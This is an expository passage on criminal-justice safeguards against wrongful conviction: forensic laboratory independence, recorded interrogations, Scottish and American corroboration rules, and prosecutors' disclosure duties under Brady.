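Recent scandals have kept the argument going. In Austin, Texas, concerns raised by an audit led to the permanent closure of the city's crime laboratory (Austin Monitor, *The implosion of Austin's crime lab*, 2017). A former DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, a state law-enforcement agency, pleaded guilty to four felonies in June 2026 (Associated Press, *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal*, 2026) and was sentenced to ten years in prison in September. The analyst's tampering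 upended convictions and forced reduced sentences (Miller, *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA*, 2026). After the allegations emerged, the bureau sent staff to Houston to study blind testing (*Board of Directors Meeting* papers, March 2026).

Houston's crime laboratory is one example of independence. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) says that the city created it as a nonprofit corporation and that it took over the city's forensic services in April 2014. Independence did not prevent misconduct there. KPRC 2's *Nearly 400 cases in Houston flagged due to forensic failures* (2024) reports that prosecutors issued 392 notices disclosing problems with an analyst the centre had dismissed. The centre still works closely with prosecutors, and its staff have trained inexperienced prosecutors to request tests and understand the results.

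England and Wales rely heavily on private forensic laboratories. The government closed its Forensic Science Service in 2012, and police forces now buy tests from private companies or do the work themselves. Police no longer employ many of the examiners, but they pay for the tests and choose what to test, so a laboratory outside the police can still depend on them. An examiner in a private laboratory can also still read about a confession in the case file. In 2017, police began reviewing about 10,000 cases over suspected data manipulation at Randox Testing Services, a private provider. Another provider, Key Forensic Services, went into administration the next year. Nobody has run the same blind tests in private and police laboratories, so these failures do not show that private ones make more mistakes.

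## Recorded interrogations: trials, surveys and laws

If the fingerprint examiner in Hallam's case had not known about the confession, the fingerprint evidence would have been more reliable, but the jury would still have heard the confession. To judge it, jurors need to know what happened during the nine hours of questioning. The detectives recorded only the last twenty minutes, so the jury has to rely on the detectives' memory or Hallam's for the rest.

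### What a complete recording lets a court check

A complete recording runs from when police explain the suspect's rights until the questioning ends. It shows how long detectives questioned the suspect, whether they threatened him, and what they said would happen if he confessed. American courts reject confessions that follow an explicit promise of leniency, but they usually accept those that follow minimization, in which the detective suggests, for example, that the crime was an accident or that the victim provoked it. According to Kassin and colleagues, such suggestions lead people to expect leniency if they confess, and some innocent people confess as a result.

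A recording also shows who first mentioned each detail of the crime. If a detective mentioned the knife in the canal first, Hallam's repeating it adds nothing to the case against him, because an innocent man could repeat it just as easily. If Hallam had led police to something they did not know about, that would be strong evidence of guilt, because they could not have told him about it.

Even honest detectives may not remember whether they or the suspect first mentioned a detail. James Trainum, a retired detective, once took a confession from a woman whom the authorities later exonerated. Years afterwards he watched the recording and discovered that he had shown her evidence and given her details that she then put into her confession. He had been so sure of her guilt that he had not noticed. In a study of interviews with children about suspected abuse, interviewers writing supposedly verbatim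 notes often credited the child with details that the interviewer's questions had prompted.

Written reports also leave out pressure. In an experiment published in 2017, Kassin and others had experienced officers investigate a staged crime, interrogate two innocent suspects and write a report. The researchers secretly recorded all 32 sessions and found that the reports often omitted tactics the officers had used. People who read a report rather than a transcript thought the interrogation was less coercive and were more likely to wrongly judge the suspect guilty.

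### Recording only the confession

When police record only the final statement, the recording doesn't show how they obtained the confession. Hallam's twenty-minute recording would show a tired but cooperative man describing the knife and the till drawer in the right order. In a real case described in A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Different Types of False Confessions and How Often They Occur* (2025), Huwe Burton's recorded confession looked uncoerced, but he had rehearsed it with investigators.

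For an innocent suspect, such a recording may be worse than none, because jurors see the convincing details without seeing where they came from. Detailed confessions can outweigh even laboratory evidence. In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, Garrett (2015) examined 26 false confessions that had come to light since an earlier study of 40. He reports that in nine of the 26 cases, courts convicted the defendant even though DNA tests had already excluded him.

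The camera angle also affects how people judge a recorded interrogation. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and colleagues filmed mock interrogations from three angles, showing only the suspect, only the interrogator, or both. People who saw only the suspect judged the interrogation less coercive than people who saw only the interrogator. Viewers tend to attribute what happens to whoever they are watching, so a confession looks more like the suspect's own choice when the detective is out of view. The angle also influenced trial judges. These experiments measured opinions of staged interrogations, not verdicts in real cases, but they are enough to justify filming both people, which adds little expense.

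### Do suspects stop talking?

Police who opposed recording often argued that suspects would refuse to speak on camera. Kassin, Melissa Russano and others tested this with real suspects in an experiment published in 2019. Palo Alto University's *The first fully randomized field experiment of police interrogations* summarises the experiment.

The experiment took place in a small city in the north-eastern United States. Police there already recorded interrogations in cases that could lead to life imprisonment, and in many others, and state law let them record without the suspect's consent. The researchers randomly assigned 122 suspects to be told or not told that they were being recorded. The camera was hidden in every case, and the lead detective did not know which suspects had been told. The researchers used the recordings to measure how often suspects looked towards the camera, how much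 they said, whether they gave up their right to silence, and what they admitted.

No suspect refused to continue or expressed reluctance because of the camera. Suspects who knew about it spoke as often and as much as those who didn't, and were as likely to waive their rights and to confess. Detectives rated the two groups as equally cooperative, truthful and anxious. On a ten-point scale of how self-conscious suspects seemed about being recorded, the average was 1.8. Fourteen months later, the researchers found no difference between the groups in how many cases had been resolved or how many suspects had been convicted.

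This is good evidence that most suspects do not care much about a hidden camera, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If half of the suspects knew about the camera, the experiment could easily have missed a 15-point fall in the percentage of suspects who confessed. It also excluded juveniles, homicides and drug crimes. Detectives had suggested that suspects might be less willing to incriminate other people on camera, and the results pointed slightly that way, but the difference was not statistically significant. Any such effect could be larger in gang cases, where naming someone is dangerous.

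The experiment also could not show how recording changes the behaviour of detectives, because police recorded every suspect in both groups. Kassin and others tested this in an earlier experiment, published in 2014. Sixty-one investigators from a midsize city's police department each interrogated a man about a staged crime, which half of the men had committed. The researchers recorded every session but told only half of the investigators. Those who knew used less minimization, and the suspects rated them as trying less hard to get a confession.

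That should protect innocent suspects. It could also lead to fewer true confessions, since minimization works on guilty people too. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* recommends replacing such tactics with interviews in which detectives build rapport, ask open questions and hold back evidence so that they can test the suspect's account against it. If these methods work as well as the review claims, police can give up minimization without losing many guilty suspects.

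### What police departments told Sullivan

In 2003, Thomas Sullivan, a Chicago lawyer, began asking police departments about their experience of recording interrogations. By 2008, he and his colleagues had interviewed more than 465 departments. Most said that recording was not expensive and did not stop suspects from talking. Detectives could watch the suspect instead of taking notes, and sometimes found incriminating remarks on the recording that they had missed at the time. They also spent less time in court defending their methods.

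Sullivan's team made unannounced calls to departments they believed already recorded interrogations routinely, rather than to a random sample. They only occasionally reached one that did not, he explains in the *Compendium*, a 2019 guide from NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers. A company that trains police in interviewing also gave its students a written questionnaire. The total eventually passed 1,000 departments, in every state.

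A department that had tried recording and given it up would rarely have been on Sullivan's list. The surveys show that many departments record routinely and are happy with it, which contradicts the claim that recording is unworkable. They are much weaker evidence about how a reluctant department would fare if the law forced it to record.

### How recording became law

England made tape recording of police interviews compulsory under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Police resisted at first, but Kassin and colleagues credit the requirement with transforming how officers question suspects. England has also banned police from lying to suspects about the evidence and adopted a less confrontational style of interviewing, so recording may not explain all of the change.

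In the United States, courts acted before legislatures. Alaska's Supreme Court required recording in *Stephan v. State* in 1985, and Minnesota's did so in 1994. The first state legislatures to require it were those of Illinois and Maine, according to Cleary (2023). Going by the dates in Garrett's *Jurisdictions that Record Police Interrogations* (2024), 13 states required recording by the end of 2009. In 2014, the federal government adopted a policy of recording suspects in custody. By August 2024, 30 states and the District of Columbia required recording.

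Some of the 30 states have narrow rules, and Garrett lists only eight as covering all crimes. California's statute covers homicides, and Rhode Island's rule, which comes from a police accreditation body, covers capital offences. Hawaii was already among the 30 because its police departments had recording policies, but a later case showed that such policies guarantee little.

Police in Kona, Hawaii, arrested Charles Zuffante in October 2021 after seeing a glass pipe in the car he was riding in. They found methamphetamine on him and later found more in the car. A detective questioned him the next day in a room with a camera. Zuffante assumed it was on, but the detective said it was not working. The detective took no notes and wrote his report a week later. At trial he testified that Zuffante had admitted owning all the drugs and selling methamphetamine. Zuffante called out "That's a lie", and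 later testified that he had not confessed to owning the drugs in the car. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years.

In 2025 Hawaii's Supreme Court overturned the conviction and sent the case back to the lower court. Schwartzberg's *Hawaii Supreme Court Announces State Constitution Requires Law Enforcement to Record All Custodial Interrogations* explains the court's reasoning that, without a recording, a defendant must either leave the detective's account unanswered or give up the right not to testify. The defence also cannot properly cross-examine the detective about unrecorded statements. The court therefore ruled that police must make video and audio recordings of all interrogations of suspects in custody at police stations, and of those elsewhere whenever feasible.

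The court extended the rule beyond police stations partly because officers in Hawaii already wear body cameras, and partly because a narrower rule might encourage them to question people outside stations. But a camera on an officer's chest mostly films the suspect, and interrogations filmed from that angle looked less coercive in Lassiter's experiments.

### Exceptions and penalties

Most recording laws excuse police if the equipment fails, there is an emergency, or the suspect blurts something out before anyone can start recording. Many also have a general exception for good cause. In 2019, 22 of the 25 state requirements then in force allowed police to stop recording if the suspect refused to speak on camera. The field experiment suggests that few suspects would refuse, so courts should be suspicious if a police department relies on this exception often.

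The most serious gap is that many recording laws apply only to suspects in custody. Under US Supreme Court decisions, someone who goes to a police station and is told he is free to leave may not legally be in custody, even if detectives then accuse him of murder. Police can use this to question him without warning him about his right to silence or recording the interview. In research by Fabiana Alceste and others, people in a suspect's position felt less free to leave than observers thought they were. Kassin and colleagues would therefore require police to record every interview with a suspect, whether or not he is in custody.

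The penalty for failing to record also varies. Alaska's courts exclude an unrecorded statement unless police had good cause. Hawaii's exclude it unless prosecutors show that recording was not feasible, which they can argue only about questioning outside a station. A broken camera like the one in Zuffante's case is therefore apparently no excuse. Elsewhere, a judge may presume that the statement is inadmissible or merely warn the jury about it. Judging by the experiments on eyewitness warnings, a warning is unlikely to help jurors tell a true confession from a false one.

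Courts in states that don't require interrogations to be recorded can be very lenient about incomplete recordings. In 2001, an Alabama appeal court accepted a partly recorded statement after someone had put the tape in the wrong way round. In 2010, the same court held that a missing part of a recording affects how much weight a statement deserves, not whether the jury may hear it.

Exclusion gives police a strong reason to record, but it can free guilty people, because it removes true confessions as well as false ones. Exclusion may also protect an innocent defendant less than it seems to. Hawaii's rule does not exclude evidence that police obtained through the unrecorded statement. If a court applied it to Hallam's confession, the jury might still hear from the fingerprint examiner whom the confession had influenced, and Hallam's sister would still be unsure about the alibi. A rule that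 excludes only unrecorded statements might even let the prosecution play the last twenty minutes, which were recorded.

### Recordings in known wrongful convictions

Garrett (2026) returned to false confessions in *Confession Contamination and DNA Exonerations, 1989-2025*, using an updated database of 455 American DNA exonerations. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, which maintains the database, reports that more than 100 of the cases involved false confessions. In nearly all of these, prosecutors had argued that the confession contained details only the culprit could have known.

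Garrett's 2024 memo states that police had not recorded any of the interrogations behind such confessions in full. The memo cites a 2011 book for this, so the claim may not hold for cases discovered since. Some interrogations were partly recorded, and *The substance of false confessions* (Garrett, 2010) discusses recorded false confessions as a separate group.

The lack of complete recordings is weaker evidence for recording as a safeguard than it appears, because many of these interrogations took place when few police departments recorded anything. If police recorded 2% of interrogations in full, and recording made no difference to wrongful convictions, a sample of 40 false confessions would still contain no complete recording about 45% of the time. Exoneration files also leave out cases that prosecutors drop before trial, including any they drop because a recording shows that the detective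 supplied the details.

A more direct test would compare confessions, wrongful convictions and clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police solve) before and after a state started recording. Confessions and clearances are common enough for this, and because states adopted their laws in different years, researchers could more easily separate the effect of recording from national trends. Wrongful convictions are much harder to study this way because the database contains only about three false-confession cases a year for the whole country, and many came to light decades after the conviction.

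*The Risk of False Confession Wrongful Convictions* (Mourtgos and Adams, 2026) uses simulations to estimate a roughly 1% risk that a lawful interrogation tactic contributes to a wrongful conviction through a false confession. The estimate depends on assumptions about quantities nobody has measured well, but if it is roughly right, a study would need a very large number of cases to detect a reduction in that risk.

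Recording interrogations has failed to prevent at least one wrongful conviction. Police in Idaho recorded their interrogations of Christopher Tapp, who falsely confessed after repeated polygraph tests, and a court still convicted him. People can watch the pressure and still believe the confession, like the judges who recognised that a confession was coerced but convicted more often because of it. Kassin and colleagues suggest that an expert might explain the recording to the jury, but say that researchers still need to test this.

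Preventing detectives from revealing details of the crime to suspects would not depend on the jury's judgment, but few departments have rules for it. The Wilson Center's *Ahead of Wrongful Conviction Day, New Report Examines Police Interrogation Policies Nationwide* (2026) covers the written policies of police in the 50 largest American cities. Of these departments, 72% required some form of recording, but only 12% had a policy designed to keep detectives from revealing such details.

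## Corroboration rules: case law and prosecution records

A corroboration rule forbids a conviction unless a second source of evidence supports the first, however convincing the first may be. It takes part of the decision away from jurors, whereas a recording helps them judge how police obtained a confession. Scotland applies a corroboration rule to almost every crime. American states have narrower rules for confessions, accomplice testimony and, in some places, testimony from jailhouse informants.

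### What Scots law requires

Prosecutors in Scotland must prove by corroborated evidence that the crime took place and that the accused committed it. A second eyewitness can corroborate the first, and so can a circumstance that another witness describes, such as an injury or a fingerprint. A case can also rest entirely on circumstantial evidence, if it comes from at least two witnesses. Scotland's highest criminal court, the High Court of Justiciary, traced the rule to biblical, Roman and church law in *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023). After the Church abolished trial by ordeal in 1215, courts across mainland Europe gradually came to require either a confession or two witnesses.

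In Scotland, defence lawyers can ask the judge at the end of the prosecution's case to acquit for lack of a second source. The judge assumes that the jury will believe the prosecution's witnesses and checks only whether there are enough sources. A Scottish judge cannot stop a case on the ground that no reasonable jury could convict. Under the Turnbull guidelines, an English judge must withdraw a case from the jury if the identification evidence is poor and nothing else supports it.

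Counting sources can mislead about how well they check each other. In *Gillespie v Macmillan* (1957), two police officers stood 440 yards apart and each started a stopwatch as a car passed. They later stopped both watches together and used the difference between the readings to calculate the car's speed. Only one officer could vouch for each starting time, but the court held that there was enough corroboration. In the 2023 ruling, the court defended this as common sense, noting that the officers had also seen that the car was speeding. But the calculation was right only if both officers had pressed their buttons at the right moment. The second officer supplied a missing part of the proof and could not have exposed a mistake by the first.

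### Second complainers and special knowledge

Many crimes happen in private, so Scottish courts have developed ways to find a second source of evidence when there seems to be only one. In *Moorov v HM Advocate* (1930), a Glasgow shop owner was accused of assaulting women who worked for him, mostly with nobody else present. The court allowed the women's accounts to corroborate one another, although each described a different incident. Mutual corroboration, often called the Moorov doctrine, applies when the incidents are close enough in time, character and circumstances to form a single course of conduct.

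If two women who have never met describe the same unusual behaviour by the same man, they are unlikely both to be lying or mistaken. The second account is valuable because it is independent of the first. That independence weakens if the women have discussed their accounts, if a detective told one what the other had said, or if both read the same news report. In the case that led to the High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against PK* (2026), two of the charges relied wholly on mutual corroboration between the accused's former partner and her twin sister. Sisters may naturally talk about such things. Talking does not make either account false, but it makes their agreement less informative than agreement between strangers, and the jury has to decide how much less.

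A confession also needs corroboration, which its own contents can help to provide. In the leading case, *Manuel v HM Advocate* (1958), Peter Manuel confessed to murder and took police to the field where he had buried a victim. Police had not known where the body was, so its discovery was strong evidence that the confession was true. Scots lawyers call this a special-knowledge confession because it shows knowledge that the culprit would have.

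Later courts applied the idea to much weaker cases. In *Wilson v HM Advocate* (1987), the court accepted that a jury can treat details as special knowledge even if other people knew them, provided it concludes that the accused learned them by committing the crime. But false confessions usually contain such details too, often because police revealed them, so most would appear to pass this test. Hallam's would have passed, because his mention of the knife and the till drawer could have counted as the second source even without the witness and the fingerprint. Without a complete recording, the rule gives little protection against a false confession.

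### From Morton to the attempt at abolition

For most of the twentieth century, Scottish judges made corroboration harder to establish in sexual cases. In *Morton v HM Advocate* (1937), a man was accused of forcing a woman into the entrance of a building and indecently assaulting her. A neighbour saw the attack but could not identify the attacker. The woman picked the accused out of an identification parade, and a relative described her distress when she got home. The court quashed the conviction because only she had identified him. It added that what a complainer (the Scottish term for an alleged victim) says soon after a crime shows only that she has been consistent, and cannot corroborate her evidence.

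Other decisions held that every crucial fact needed its own corroboration. In a rape case, the prosecution came to need a second source for each of penetration, lack of consent and the attacker's identity. In *Smith v Lees* (1997), the court ruled that a complainer's distress, seen by someone else, could support her evidence that she had not consented but not her evidence of what the accused had done.

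In a 2011 review for the Scottish government, the judge Lord Carloway recommended abolishing the corroboration requirement. The government introduced a bill to do this and to raise the jury majority needed for a conviction to two-thirds as a replacement safeguard. Lawyers and judges objected, so the retired judge Lord Bonomy led a second review of what other protections would be needed. In 2015 he recommended keeping corroboration for confessions and for hearsay, meaning a witness's report of what someone else said. The government then dropped abolition from the bill.

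### The 2023 ruling on distress

Change came through the courts instead. The Lord Advocate, who heads Scotland's prosecution service, can refer a point of law to the appeal court after a trial, but the court's answer does not reverse an acquittal. Lord Advocate Dorothy Bain used this power to challenge *Smith v Lees*. Lawyers usually call the resulting case Lord Advocate's Reference No 1 of 2023, but it is also known as the reference against CLB, after the accused's initials.

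The complainer in that case said that CLB raped her in his flat while her boyfriend was out for about 15 minutes. The boyfriend testified that CLB answered the door apparently naked, and that she then came out screaming that CLB had raped her. CLB had told police there was no sexual contact. The trial judge told the jury that the timing and CLB's nakedness could corroborate penetration, but that her distress could not. The jury acquitted him.

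Seven judges unanimously overruled *Smith v Lees*. According to the Judiciary of Scotland's *Lord Advocate's Reference No. 1 of 2023* (2023), an official summary, they found that the law had originally required two witnesses to prove a case and had wrongly come to require them for individual facts. Prosecutors still had to corroborate that the crime took place and that the accused committed it, but not each element of the crime separately. A complainer's distress, and what she said while distressed, could now support her whole account of a rape.

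In *Smith v Lees*, one judge had objected that distress does not show what caused it, and that the cause might have been a bad dream. The 2023 court answered that the complainer had already testified to the cause, and that corroboration only had to support or confirm her evidence, not prove the crime by itself. This reasoning is sound on whether an attack happened, because severe distress minutes after a woman leaves a flat is more likely if someone has just attacked her there than if nothing happened. Distress is much weaker evidence of who attacked her, because a victim who has mistaken her attacker's identity will be just as upset.

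### Is an early statement a second source?

The 2023 court had not dealt with identity. A year later, nine judges considered it in two more cases that had ended in acquittals. In one, a man called PG was charged with abusing two young brothers while babysitting in 1990. One of the brothers had told his stepfather about it at the time, in a matter-of-fact way. In the other, a woman found crying at a bus stop told passers-by that she had been raped. Carloway (2024) explained in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* that the court had to decide whether a complainer's early statement could corroborate their later testimony if they had shown no distress, and whether it could corroborate the attacker's identity as well as the crime.

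All nine judges accepted that an early statement could corroborate the crime, and eight accepted that it could also corroborate identity. The statement must be recent and made to the first person the complainer could naturally have confided in, though courts allow considerable latitude in sexual cases. The majority reasoned that someone who makes such a statement has had little time to invent a story. They also treated the person who heard it as a separate witness, who can describe what the complainer said and how. Lord Boyd gave the example of a child who comes home from a family visit and tells her mother that "Uncle Johnny" did something bad. He thought that letting the mother's evidence corroborate what happened but not who did it would bring the law into disrepute.

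Lady Paton dissented on identity. In her example, a robber holds up a petrol station and his scarf slips. The employee runs outside and shouts to a customer that he recognised Peter Smith, a local man. The employee is honest but mistaken. Smith has no alibi, and police find nothing to connect him to the robbery. The empty till and the employee's distress corroborate the robbery, but the customer never saw the robber's face and can only repeat the name. Lady Paton concluded that the identification still has "one single source". Under the majority's rule, the case would go to the jury.

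A prompt statement offers some protection against later contamination. If the witness in Hallam's case had named him to a neighbour before police became involved, no detective could have supplied the name. Lord Boyd similarly suggests that an early identification may be more reliable than a later one. But a prompt statement does not protect against a mistake or lie that was there from the start, because the complainer's testimony will repeat it. The majority's reasoning also fits awkwardly with the rule for confessions. Under guidance for Scottish judges, which Lady Paton quotes, two people who heard the accused make the same simple confession do not corroborate each other, because their evidence comes from one source.

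Lady Paton's compromise is also hard to defend. She accepted that an early statement could corroborate the crime, although in many rape cases the complainer is the only source for that as well. Barclay argues in *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus* that such a statement must be able to corroborate either everything or nothing. Lord Boyd answered her practical concern by saying that most complainers in sexual cases already know the accused, so mistaken identity is rare. That reduces the danger Lady Paton described, but the main dispute in most of those cases is whether the complainer is telling the truth about consent, and the complainer's own earlier statement is only of limited help in resolving it.

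### When DNA confirms what nobody disputes

The reference against PK, decided on 25 September 2026, extended the 2023 ruling. A jury had convicted PK of raping and sexually assaulting his former partner, among other crimes. Swabs taken after two of the alleged rapes contained his sperm. PK said she had always consented. The Lord Advocate asked whether the DNA evidence could corroborate her account of rape, even though consensual sex would have left the same evidence.

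The court said yes. In *The death of corroboration*, Roddy Dunlop writes that the requirement is now "dead" in any meaningful sense for sexual offences. Dunlop leads the Faculty of Advocates, the body for Scottish barristers, and represented the accused in the 2023 case. He objects that the DNA has no bearing on consent, the only question in dispute.

He is right on that point. If both sides agree that sex took place, finding sperm is equally likely whether PK is guilty or innocent, so it should not change the odds of guilt. The same finding would have been very damaging to CLB, who had denied any sexual contact. The answer follows fairly naturally from the 2023 ruling, since the DNA confirms part of the complainer's account and prosecutors no longer have to separately corroborate the lack of consent. But it allows evidence with no value on the disputed issue to satisfy the corroboration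 rule.

Dunlop goes too far in suggesting that DNA will be available in practically every case involving sexual contact. Many complainers go to the police too late for a forensic examination.

| Second source | Error it can help to expose | Error it may leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Another complainer (Moorov) | A lie or mistake by one complainer | A story they share because of contact or publicity |
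| Special knowledge in a confession | A confession by someone who knows nothing about the crime | Details that police or the press supplied |
| Distress seen by someone else | An invented incident | Mistaken identity |
| The complainer's early statement | A story that changed later | A mistake or lie present from the start |
| DNA showing sexual contact | A false claim or denial that sex took place | A false account of consent |

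### The arguments of complainers and defendants

Rape usually has no eyewitness except the complainer, so a rule that requires a second source excludes many true accusations, and can do so however strong her evidence is. Rape Crisis Scotland's *Judgment from the High Court of Justiciary Appeal Court* points out that survivors often delay reporting, by which time there may be no forensic evidence of penetration. Such a case can still reach court in England, but was far less likely to do so in Scotland. The 2023 ruling helps a woman who told a friend that night and the police a month later, but one who told nobody for years still needs other support, such as a second complainer.

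The 2024 ruling also removed an unfair distinction between complainers who cry and those who do not. In Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences*, the legal scholar Andrew Tickell said this is arguably more consistent with what is known about trauma, because people react in different ways. He expects more cases to pass the legal test as a result. Bain said the rulings would improve access to justice for many more victims. *Reinterpreting the Scottish corroboration requirement* (2025) argues that the 2023 decision could be considered a "feminist judgment", in a field where critics have long accused the law of gendered assumptions.

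Defence lawyers answer that corroboration gave the accused protection that other safeguards provide elsewhere. In the 2023 case they warned that a complainer could in effect prove her own case before a jury that could convict by a bare majority. Many other countries require unanimity or a large majority, or let judges stop weak cases. The lawyers also argued that Parliament should make a change of this size, because it can consult the public and add new protections at the same time. This argument about procedure is strong, because Parliament had considered abolishing the rule with a two-thirds jury majority attached, and the courts then relaxed it without being able to provide one. The judges replied that they had to answer the question put to them and were correcting earlier judges' errors.

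The majority in 2024 relied on the remaining safeguards, which Lord Pentland called "ample and robust". They include cross-examination, disclosure, defence evidence, appeals and the standard of proof. One of these has since come into question. Scottish Legal News' *Sexual Offences* reports that in November 2025 the UK Supreme Court found that Scottish courts' approach to admitting evidence in sexual-offence trials since 2013 was liable to infringe defendants' right to a fair trial. The court dismissed the two appeals before it, so the problem does not make every such trial unfair. But a court that allows a case to proceed on a complainer's word and her earlier statement needs to be especially careful about what the defence may use to challenge her.

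### Jury majorities and verdicts

Scottish criminal juries have 15 members. Until recently, eight votes were enough to convict, and jurors could choose between guilty, not guilty and "not proven", which was also an acquittal. The trials of CLB, PG and JM all ended in not proven verdicts. The Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025 abolished that verdict and raised the majority needed for a conviction to two-thirds, or ten of the 15 jurors.

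The stricter majority gives defendants some of the protection that the abandoned bill had offered in exchange for corroboration. For about two years after the 2023 ruling, before the change arrived, juries could still convict by eight votes to seven under the looser rule. The stricter majority also protects against a different kind of error than corroboration does. Ten jurors are harder to persuade than eight, but they all hear the same witness. If the petrol station employee is sincere and convincing but wrong, he may mislead all 15, and a truly independent second source could show his mistake.

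### American rules

American law does not generally require corroboration, so a jury can convict on one eyewitness's word. Many states, however, require some support for a confession. Under the traditional corpus delicti rule, prosecutors need evidence apart from the confession that a crime occurred. The rule is meant to prevent cases like that of the Boorn brothers, who confessed to killing a man who was still alive. It would not have helped Hallam, because nobody doubted that someone had stabbed the shopkeeper, and the rule does not require independent evidence of who committed the crime.

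Federal courts and some states use a trustworthiness test instead. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court required substantial independent evidence that the defendant's statement was trustworthy. This test is more directly about whether the confession is true, and also works for crimes that leave no physical trace. But when a court treats a confession as trustworthy because its details match the crime, the test has the same weakness as the Scottish special-knowledge rule.

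Accomplices have an obvious reason to blame someone else, often a lighter sentence. Federal courts allow a conviction on an accomplice's word alone if the jury believes it. California, New York and Texas require other evidence that connects the defendant with the crime, not just proof that it took place. These rules therefore address who committed the crime, which corpus delicti leaves open. The protection they offer still depends on where the other evidence comes from. In the Georgia rape case that Dror and Hampikian studied, an accomplice's account was corroborated by a DNA interpretation from analysts who knew about the case.

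Some states also require corroboration of testimony from jailhouse informants, prisoners who say that a defendant confessed to them in custody. Texas passed such a law in 2009 and California in 2011. California's law lets one informant corroborate another only if the side calling the informant shows that the two have not communicated about the subject of the testimony. A similar test would suit mutual corroboration between victims less well, because victims, unlike most informants, have good reasons to talk to one another.

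### What prosecution records can show

For the 2011 review, prosecutors re-examined serious cases that they had dropped for lack of evidence. They judged that most would have had a reasonable prospect of conviction without the corroboration rule. This suggests that the rule stopped many cases, but the finding depends on prosecutors' predictions of what juries would have done, and it doesn't show how many of the suspects were guilty.

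Whether a corroboration rule does more good than harm depends on what share of the people it saves from conviction are innocent, which is unknown. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, that share must be more than one in 11. It could easily be lower if a large majority of the accusations the rule blocks are true, but it could be higher if the blocked cases include many honest but mistaken identifications.

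Predictions about the effect of the 2023 ruling varied. The Herald's *Appeal court changes rules around corroboration rape cases* said that hundreds of unprosecuted cases could now reach court, while STV News' *Thousands more rapists could be prosecuted in Scotland after seismic court ruling* put the possible number in the thousands. Police recorded 15,704 sexual crimes in the year to September 2025, up 7% from 14,651 the year before, so prosecutions might have risen even without the ruling. To isolate the ruling's effect, researchers would have to compare the share of reported cases that prosecutors dropped for insufficient evidence before and after October 2023.

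More prosecutions may not lead to proportionately more convictions. Barclay warns against expecting more rape convictions soon. Prosecutors can now bring cases that previously failed the test, but jurors may still have a reasonable doubt about them.

There is no good measurement of how many wrongful convictions corroboration prevents in Scotland or the United States. Comparing Scotland with England would not isolate its effect, because the two also differ in jury size, required majorities and judges' powers to stop a case. Comparing Scottish cases before and after the courts' recent relaxation of corroboration would also be unreliable, because the 2025 Act changed verdicts and majorities soon afterwards, and wrongful convictions often take many years to come to light. Scottish Legal News' *Wave of sex offence appeals could be just beginning* reports that 20 people convicted of rape or other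 serious sexual offences have applied to have their cases reviewed. These applications do not establish that the convictions were wrong, and even a successful one might concern a fault in the trial unrelated to corroboration.

The case for corroboration therefore rests mainly on how probabilities combine when pieces of evidence are independent. A second source strengthens the first only to the extent that it could have contradicted it. A second complainer who has never met the first satisfies this condition, as does a body found where only the killer knew to look. A complainer's own earlier statements satisfy it only in part, and DNA that both sides expected to find does not satisfy it.

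## What exoneration files show about disclosure and DNA testing

A second source of evidence can expose a mistake only if the defence knows about it. Hallam's lawyers never heard about the taxi driver who had described a different man to the police. Disclosure should bring such evidence out before the verdict. DNA testing can reveal an error years later, if someone has kept the physical evidence.

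### The American duty and the test of materiality

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors deny a defendant a fair trial if they suppress favourable evidence that is "material" to guilt or punishment, even in good faith. The rule also covers impeachment evidence, which undermines a prosecution witness. Under *United States v. Bagley* (1985), evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court held that judges must consider all the undisclosed evidence together, and that prosecutors must find out what favourable evidence the police hold. For example, a prosecutor could not excuse failing to disclose a taxi driver's call that helped the defence by saying that the detective never mentioned it.

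Appeal judges apply the Bagley test after a trial, but prosecutors have to apply it beforehand, because Brady doesn't require them to disclose immaterial evidence. In *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, Gross, Possley and colleagues (2021) call this requirement incoherent. Before trial, a prosecutor doesn't know how the witnesses will perform or what leads the defence might find. Prosecutors also want to win and tend to be optimistic about their chances.

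A prosecutor who sincerely believes the defendant is guilty is likely to misjudge which evidence is material. In the earlier worked example, treating three linked items of evidence as independent raised the odds of guilt from 72:1 to 4,608:1. Suppose the taxi driver's description is ten times as likely if Hallam is innocent as if Hallam is guilty. A prosecutor who starts from 4,608:1 will still be 99.8% sure of Hallam's guilt after hearing it. That prosecutor may honestly consider the description immaterial, and so withhold evidence that could have corrected the overconfidence. A prosecutor who starts from 72:1 will be only 88% sure, which is below the 91% threshold that Blackstone's ratio implies.

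Other American rules are stricter. According to Gross and colleagues, every state has a professional rule requiring prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defense, whether or not it is material, and 34 states have similar rules about what the two sides must exchange before trial. But courts rarely overturn a conviction because a prosecutor broke these rules, while they must overturn one for a proven Brady violation.

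The constitutional duty to disclose evidence is also weak before a guilty plea. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not disclose impeachment evidence before a defendant pleads guilty. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose evidence that points directly to innocence, as Turner and Redlich (2016) explain in *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases*. West Virginia's supreme court required prosecutors to disclose such evidence during plea negotiations when it let Joseph Buffey withdraw his plea.

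### The Glossip ruling

A defendant has an easier test to meet if prosecutors knowingly let a witness lie. Since 1959, the Supreme Court has required prosecutors to correct testimony they know is false. When they don't, the defendant should get a new trial if there is any reasonable likelihood that the lie affected the verdict.

The Court applied this rule in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* in February 2025. A jury had convicted Richard Glossip of arranging a 1997 murder, mainly on the word of the killer, Justin Sneed, who testified to avoid the death penalty. Sneed told the jury he had never seen a psychiatrist. Notes the state released decades later indicated that the prosecutor knew this was false. The Court ordered a new trial. By then Glossip had faced nine execution dates and eaten three last meals, according to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

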